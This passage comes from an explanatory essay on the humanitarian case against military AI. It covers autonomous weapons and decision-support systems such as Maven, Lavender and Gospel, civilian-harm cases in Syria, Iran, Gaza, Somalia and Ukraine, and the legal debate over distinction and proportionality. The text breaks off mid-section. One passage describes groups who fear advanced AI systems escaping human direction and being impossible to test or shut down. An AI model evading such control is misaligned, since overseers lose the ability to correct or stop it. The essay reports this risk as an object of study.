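# The humanitarian case against military AI, and how advocates should weigh it against other AI risks

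## What military AI is, and who objects to it

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from sorting intelligence reports to guiding weapons. Humanitarian organisations, lawyers and philosophers make the humanitarian case against it, which is that some of these uses will kill or injure people whom the laws of war protect, or will kill people in a way nobody should accept, whoever the victims are. Their opponents answer that the technology can spare civilians and that existing law is enough to govern it.

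The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect and assist people in armed conflict, defines military AI broadly, to include not only autonomous weapons but also decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. For years diplomats discussed only the weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls these weapons "an important yet narrow field of application" and dates the broader discussion to late 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI beyond weapon systems.

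### Weapons, advice and early warning

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that the weapon's sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored description of a type of target, such as a class of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not choose the particular target, and probably cannot know which one will trigger the weapon, or exactly when and where.

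An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do the close-in guns that ships use to shoot down missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx. A missile that homes in on a target a person has chosen does not fit, however sophisticated its guidance. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote of "fully autonomous weapons" as future weapons, whereas the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as already in use because it counts mines and anti-missile guns. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states still disagree about the wording, because the definition decides which weapons a treaty would cover.

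A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a human approves or rejects them. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such tools combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals into analyses, recommendations and predictions. Israel's Gospel is one example. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes it as a system that processes battlefield data to make tactical recommendations. The ICRC does not oppose all software of this kind. Some armies already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, and similar tools could alert troops to civilians or to protected emblems. But the ICRC worries that the officer who approves a strike may become "a human rubber stamp" through automation bias, the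 tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Stress makes this bias worse.

Militaries also use AI in strategic functions, above all in the systems that warn national leaders of a nuclear attack. North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for missiles and aircraft approaching the United States and Canada, has a tool named Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously had to work with separate systems. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder as an example of AI contributing to nuclear early warning.

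Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, seems to disagree. A retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each counts as AI and as part of the nuclear system. Mishra and Reiner count decades-old, rule-based missile-warning software as AI, and they include the sensors' data in the nuclear system. Shanahan separates the formal command system from the many sensors, networks and intelligence tools around it, and thinks AI will almost certainly enter those. In both accounts, the danger is that a leader with minutes to decide might act on false information without knowing that AI had helped to produce it, rather than that a computer might launch the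 weapons itself.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field describe human involvement by the person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only when a person commands it. An operator who approves a target that Gospel proposes is in the loop. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can choose and fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with an anti-missile gun supervised by a sailor. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack, as with a buried mine.

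Terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful, but they describe only a person's place in the process, not what that person knows, how long they have to decide, or whether refusing would be welcome. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review from a group that studies the ethics of AI, cites a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that an operator with too much data falls into clicking "accept" again and again. So an analyst in the loop who approves targets every few seconds may exercise less judgement than a sailor on the loop who watches an empty stretch of sea. Campaigners responded by asking for "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand each use of force and be able to direct and stop it. There is still disagreement about what counts as meaningful.

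### Three rules of war, and why the target matters

Most of the legal argument depends on three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits whom armed forces may attack and how. The summaries here follow the ICRC.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or are too badly wounded or sick to fight. Objects can change status too. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only during that use.

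*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Nobody may launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule sets no numerical ratio. Attackers must make the judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee, so the death toll alone cannot settle whether they broke the rule.

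The rule of *precautions in attack* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were mistaken. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account.

These duties fall on people. In the ICRC's view, a machine can carry out technical tasks, but a commander must judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon must do so when activating it, for every strike that might follow.

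That is not very hard for a gun that shoots down missiles. An incoming missile is a military object when the crew switches the gun on and is still one when the gun fires. It carries no people and cannot surrender. The ICRC finds that armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons in a similar way, against missiles, radars or warships. In most cases civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

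A drone that searches an area for people to attack may find a civilian or a fighter who has just been wounded. Its sensors may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise a rifle. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Many critics also believe that no machine should choose a human being to kill, however accurate it is, a moral objection that does not apply to a gun aimed at missiles.

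Many weapons fall between the gun and the drone. The ICRC compares a weapon that recognises the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, which is unlikely to hit a merchant ship by mistake, with one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers use, which may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Both weapons target objects and have the same degree of autonomy, but they differ in how reliably they can tell the target from everything around it. A defensive gun can also be unsafe, because enemies can hack or deceive its sensors and it can interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways.

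### From "Losing Humanity" to "Slaughterbots"

The organised campaign began on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*, a report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. It argued mainly that machines lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations.

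Critics had objected to these weapons before. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, people had confused the weapons with remotely piloted drones, and the arguments against them ranged from robots' inability to tell civilians from soldiers to a supposed human right "to be killed only by other humans". *Losing Humanity* used the loop vocabulary to exclude ordinary drones. The blog also described the report as a sign that Human Rights Watch meant to lead a coalition, probably with its partners from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns had documented the harm, recruited sympathetic states and asked for a ban, and they had ended in treaties in 1997 and 2008. The new campaign could follow this model only in part, because it wanted to act before there was any harm to document.

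Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with Human Rights Watch as coordinator, launched in April 2013, and that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria in May. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement also adopted a resolution that year urging states to consider the humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, which its *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* describes as its first call on the subject. In November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members of this UN treaty decide by consensus, and had already agreed to a ban on blinding lasers.

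Diplomats took up the question about a year after the report came out, which is fast for arms control, but then they slowed down. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records broad agreement that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over the use of force. Using three different adjectives for the same idea left much unsettled. States handed the work to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. In November 2026 they were still agreeing to more talks without a firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

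The formal group first met in November 2017. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill people, including politicians and students, with a small explosive charge. *Losing Humanity* had mostly dealt with whether an army's robots could obey the laws of war, whereas *Slaughterbots* depicts a cheap weapon of mass killing used by people with no interest in obeying those laws.

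### Who the advocates are

The Future of Life Institute also works on the dangers of far more capable AI. Its part in the film shows that by 2017 the opponents of military AI had become a mixed group, with some shared conclusions but quite different priorities.

Humanitarian disarmament organisations judge weapons by their effects on people and usually want a treaty. They include Human Rights Watch and smaller groups whose interests have spread beyond weapons. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian institute, asks states in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* to scrutinise decision-support systems and civilian AI that armies can adapt. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom raises broader concerns about racial and gender bias, privacy, environmental harm and war profiteering (WILPF, 2025).

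The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) overlaps with these groups but has to be able to talk to every army, and it presents itself as neutral. It has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons and now recommends binding rules. Its language has also become stronger. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. The ICRC wants AI decision-support tools kept out of nuclear command and control altogether.

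AI ethics groups, such as the AI Now Institute in New York, approach military AI through the study of harms AI already causes, including discrimination, surveillance and wrongful strikes. They are more concerned about a targeting system in use today, linked to recorded civilian deaths, than about a robot that has not been built. MINT Lab makes a related complaint that the research it surveys includes too little evidence of what is actually happening and too few perspectives from the people affected. It suggests that scholars are more comfortable theorising about future risk.

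Groups concerned with loss-of-control risk fear that advanced AI systems will escape human direction, with catastrophic results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is one of the oldest. These groups are much less concerned with an anti-missile gun than with military competition, which might push states to hand decisions to systems they cannot reliably test or shut down. In MINT Lab's summary, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat autonomous weapons as one of several interacting dangers, which also include arms races, accidents and loss of control.

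Some donors compare causes before they give, commonly by asking how large a problem is, how few resources it already gets, and how far more effort would reduce it. Some of them fund work on military AI. Longview Philanthropy funded Mishra and Reiner's primer on nuclear command, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed it, although the primer deliberately leaves out AI of human or greater ability. Nuclear command may be the easiest issue for the arms-control and loss-of-control camps to work on together, but it is very different from the drone strikes that humanitarian campaigners have in mind.

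Anyone who takes up this cause must therefore decide which systems they oppose, on what grounds, and what they want governments to do about them. They must also decide how much effort the cause deserves when the same money and working hours could go to work on biased software at home or on controlling much more powerful AI.

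## Showing what military AI has done to civilians

To show that AI contributed to a civilian's death, an advocate has to establish that the armed force used an AI system in that attack, what the system recommended, what people did with the recommendation, and what would probably have happened without it.

News stories usually establish only that an army used the system, which is the easiest fact to establish and the weakest evidence of what the system did to civilians. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm, divides an attack into six stages, from collecting sensor data to assessing the damage. AI can be used at any stage, so an army that "used AI" may have used it to detect new trucks in a satellite photograph or to put a man's name on a list of people to kill.

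Whether the system made a difference always has to be inferred, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It made no difference if officers would have picked the same building from the same out-of-date file, but it did if it found a target that analysts had missed. Even when its recommendations are as good as an analyst's, it can make a difference by producing so many that people stop checking them.

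### A car near Barisha

Most of the American cases involve Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts as a set of computer-vision algorithms that look for people and vehicles in drone and satellite images and video, and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that merges many feeds on one screen. Palantir stepped in after Google withdrew in 2018. US forces began using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

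In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the US surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

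This case comes unusually close to meeting all four requirements. The military used Maven, which detected the vehicle, and a commander acted on the detection. The human observers had not seen the car, so its passengers might well have got home without Maven. But an algorithm that draws a box around a vehicle has not classified it as hostile, and it is unclear what the commander knew or checked before ordering the attack. A helicopter crew might also have spotted the car a minute later.

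Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, grades the evidence as "press reporting only". The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

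The death tolls differ by about twenty. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported at least 156 deaths, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The UN's news service reports more than 150, including about 120 children, in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Earlier figures were higher. In March the UN human rights chief cited "a reported 168" dead in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). The figure of at least 175 comes from Iran's ambassador to the UN, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Advocates can use the lowest figure and name its source without weakening their case.

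There is little doubt that American forces fired. Two US officials said in March that this was the preliminary finding of a military investigation, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The head of US Central Command, which runs the war, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, noted in September that Washington had yet to claim responsibility.

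In its report, published that month, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard, used in inquiries, is lower than a criminal court's. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. They concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

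The mission also found that the school building "was the intended point of impact". That doesn't mean anyone knew the building was full of children. The mission faulted the United States for failing to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military. The rule of precautions requires this verification, and an army can break that rule with or without AI.

So the mistake was in choosing the target, and anyone who looked could have found evidence against it. According to satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school, and describes flaws in the target databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings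 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's own target-development platform contained those warnings.

#### What the Pentagon's review adds

Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon review relies on officials involved in the review. According to the summary of that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline mentions only AI, which is one of those four factors. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had been cut from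 ten people to one.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives the opposing account, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because relying too heavily on a machine is a human failing, as is dismissing its warnings. If the sources are right that humans were to blame, the software did not pick the school by itself, but the officers may still have skipped a check because they trusted the software or because it had given them too much to check. People inside the military who lost staff also have reason to emphasise the cuts, and those who run the software have reason to blame its users.

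#### What nobody has shown about Maven

US forces certainly used Maven in the campaign. Senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven therefore likely had some part in the strike on the school. But that would not show that it caused a mistake, since it would have supported nearly all mistaken strikes even if it caused none of them.

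The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, only ranked a target that an analyst had entered in a database years before, or only matched the target to a missile. It also does not know who reviewed the entry, how long they took, or whether the re-verification alerts reached them.

American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they had the wrong location for their intended target, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to the site they hit. An outdated entry for the Minab compound could have misled a planner using a paper map just as easily.

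The best argument that AI made a difference at Minab concerns speed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the humans behind them might have been unable to keep up. If a smaller staff could build such a long list only because software did work that had once taken analysts hours, AI contributed even though the error came from an old file. However, planners could have prepared much of the first day's list beforehand, so the 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target. A different use of AI might also have caught the error. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services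 such as Google Maps could flag sites for a person to review.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The public has a record of the strike at Minab but little information about the software. The software in Gaza has been described in detail, but there is hardly any way to connect it to particular strikes.

The description comes mainly from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The Gospel targeting system marks buildings rather than people.

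According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed, and that it often bombed the men at home with their families.

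An error rate of 10 per cent would mean Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The estimate also leaves out people who had links to Hamas but may still have been civilians under the laws of war, and relatives and neighbours, who could die in a strike even when Lavender had identified the man correctly.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources rather than a list of people soldiers may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Some of this disagreement is about words, since a database that produces a score can work as a list if officers treat it as one. But the officers' account of 20-second approvals conflicts with the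 army's account of how carefully people checked targets, and only the army's own records could settle which is right.

Later reporting has confirmed more about the army's rules than about its software. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths in total by then. On those figures about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians, though the database would miss fighters whose names the army did not know. The military disputed the numbers.

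The permissive rules make it hard to say what would have happened without Lavender. An army willing to kill 20 civilians to reach one junior militant will kill many civilians whatever target list it uses. But bombing on this scale also requires a great many targets, and AI may have been essential for producing them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system could produce 100 in a day. If that is roughly right, the software made so many strikes possible under rules that permitted the civilian deaths. A skeptic could answer that Israel would have bombed heavily after 7 October anyway, perhaps with worse information about whom it was hitting.

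### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Counting deaths across many strikes, before and after an army adopts AI, avoids having to reconstruct any single decision. Shabibi tried this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (November 2026), using records from Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

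| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So around 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and around 19 came from a higher death rate per strike.

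A critic of Maven could find both changes suggestive, because the programme was meant to find more targets faster and its early models were poor. Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

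However, the rules for strikes changed in the same year. US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened those requirements. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The table shows more strikes and more deaths per strike. Looser rules would be expected to produce that pattern, but so would a targeting system that found more people to attack and was often wrong about them, which means the totals cannot separate the two explanations.

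Yemen suggests that loosening the rules could by itself lead to many more strikes. The administration loosened them there too in 2017, and Central Command announced more than 120 strikes that year, far more than in 2016 and before Maven was first deployed anywhere. A better test in Somalia would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. Failing that, researchers could look separately at the months of 2017 after the rules changed and before Maven arrived. If deaths per strike had already risen by then, Maven would be a less likely cause.

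The data also have weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the collection of evidence changed partway through the "after" period. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The table's two totals cover only four of those years but add up to 104, which is above the bottom of that range, probably because they include alleged strikes that Airwars cannot firmly tie to US forces. The numbers are also small. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians and about 31 of the 153 later ones did, a difference that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

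Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures neither support Palantir's statement nor show that Maven killed anyone.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

All of these cases involve decision-support systems. According to Bot Mutiny, systems like Maven would fall outside the treaty on autonomous weapons that states have been discussing, because they help select targets but do not strike them. For evidence about weapons that do both, people usually look to Ukraine.

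Most of the autonomy documented in Ukraine is narrower than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a small attack drone just before it arrives. Developers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last stretch. Like a homing missile, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She also concluded that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration.

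Lock-on software can still kill the wrong person. Someone may walk up to the target after the link fails, when the pilot can no longer turn the drone away, or the software may lose the target truck and lock on to a similar one. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike too.

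Human pilots appear to have caused most of the civilian drone deaths that investigators have documented. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine recorded 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. These drones usually carry cameras that let their pilots watch the target until the strike. In May 2025 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province amounted to crimes against humanity. Human control did not protect civilians in those attacks, because the pilots were trying to kill them.

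Some manufacturers advertise drones that can find and attack targets without a pilot, and armies may already have used them on people, but this is very hard to prove. The same drone can often attack with or without a pilot, and neither the wreckage nor a video of the impact will usually show whether a person or a program chose the target. An investigator would need the drone's software and its flight log. The software may be destroyed in the explosion, and the army that launched the drone has little reason to hand over the log. So no one has a reliable count of civilians killed by autonomous drones in Ukraine, and a low number of confirmed cases would not show that few had been killed.

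### The missing records

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi writes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is classified.

Armies also undercount the dead, with or without AI. By February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted to two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 civilian deaths. The US military has since become more forthcoming about some incidents, but *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that its figures for 2025 still leave out dozens of victims. An army that does not accept that a person died is unlikely to investigate what part its software played in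 the death.

Information about the Minab strike has emerged slowly, even though the strike is widely known. Lawmakers say that the general in charge of the review submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

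Even a full report on Minab would describe only one disaster. To find out whether AI makes such disasters more common, researchers would also need logs of ordinary strikes, showing what the software proposed, who approved it and how long they took, along with records of the targets that officers rejected. These records might show that officers approve bad recommendations every day without anyone outside noticing. They might equally show that officers call off attacks when the software spots a family in a house, which Airwars would miss because no strike took place.

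## Making and testing the legal case

Advocates can make a legal case without the missing strike records, because most of it concerns what an autonomous weapon could lawfully do rather than what one has done. They argue that a machine cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or from someone surrendering, and cannot weigh civilian lives against military gain. They say the commander who launches it cannot make up for either failing, because nobody knows at launch when, where or what it will attack. They add that weapons reviews will not catch the problem and that no one will answer for an unlawful killing. They conclude that existing law is not enough and that states need a new treaty.

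Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) as a detailed early reply to *Losing Humanity*. They distinguish weapons that are unlawful however they are used from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. Anyone who thinks existing law bans autonomous weapons as a class must therefore show that no army could use one lawfully anywhere. Warships carry autonomous anti-missile guns that can be used lawfully, so the argument has to be about particular weapons and uses.

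### Telling a fighter from a civilian

In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge from behaviour who is about to attack. Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that machines will misread this behaviour because they lack emotions and cultural knowledge. It points to the software armies already use to suggest targets, which can draw on data such as mobile phone signals. These signals do not give a phone's exact position or prove who is carrying it.

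Even very accurate software can mark more civilians than fighters where fighters are rare. If a weapon classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly and searches a town where 20 of 1,000 adults are fighters, it would correctly mark 19 fighters but also wrongly mark 49 civilians. A test of the same software on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would be far more reassuring, because 95 per cent of the people it marked would be soldiers.

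Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law cannot hold machines to a higher standard than people, and that people often do badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These are good examples of machines measuring things better than frightened or hurried people do, but they are weak evidence that a machine could tell whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

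The two sides disagree less on that harder problem than they appear to. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel weapon meant for cities must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that it is unlawful in itself if it cannot. They defend weapons without that ability only where there are no civilians to hit, such as a remote desert or a stretch of sea far from shipping routes. Even there, the military must be able to confine the weapon to the area and arguably to a period of time, since few places stay empty for long.

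Using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, such as in an empty desert, does not protect soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded. Schmitt and Thurnher answer the general objection that these weapons cannot read intentions by noting that armies already fire at targets beyond visual range. Their example is the Phoenix missile, which can hit an aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. But aircrew at that distance have few ways to surrender, whereas infantry can drop their rifles and raise their hands. A weapon that targets infantry has to recognise when they surrender, or it will kill people the law protects.

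The law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure. Schmitt and Thurnher read this rule as applying only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They suggest that engineers could set a threshold, with a child-sized figure counting against an attack and a person firing a weapon counting for it. A machine does not need to protect itself, so if the army programmed it to, it could also wait to fire until someone shot at it. That would be a real advantage over a nervous soldier.

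Human Rights Watch thinks it "implausible" that machines could ever do all this. A legal case that depends on this forecast could fail if the technology improves. A safer argument is that an army must prove, before deploying a weapon, that it can distinguish people who may lawfully be attacked from those who may not, in the conditions where it will be used.

### Putting a number on proportionality

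Software can already do part of a proportionality assessment. US forces estimate likely civilian casualties from the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why an autonomous weapon could not make the same calculation. But the estimate only determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be. That officer still has to decide whether the military gain justifies the expected deaths, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. The gain from a strike also changes during a war, since destroying a headquarters is worth more at the start than when the enemy is already collapsing.

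Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a human decide in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target. They think one civilian death for one enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander could adjust the limit before launch or by radio, and future software might raise it for a tank heading towards the front and lower it for one driving away. If even one death would be too many, the commander should not launch the weapon.

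Human Rights Watch objects that proportionality takes "distinctively human judgement" and that a weapon will meet situations nobody anticipated. Schmitt and Thurnher largely concede that machines will not soon assess military advantage on their own. The remaining dispute is whether a person may make the judgement once, in advance, for attacks that have not yet taken shape. The rule refers to a "concrete and direct" advantage, which is hard to reconcile with allowing a fixed number of civilian deaths per tank. If the limit were one, a weapon could destroy 20 tanks and kill 20 civilians without exceeding it, even though destroying the last few tanks might gain the army very little. A commander could also cap total civilian deaths. Setting limits in advance is most defensible for a short mission against a few targets of a known kind, and becomes less so as the mission gets longer and the targets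 more varied.

### Taking precautions before the target is known

A commander who does not know the exact target can still find out who lives in the area, limit where and how long the weapon flies, and choose what kinds of object it may attack. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that human judgement enters through these decisions, and that phrases like "out of the loop" mislead because a person has set the limits and ordered the launch.

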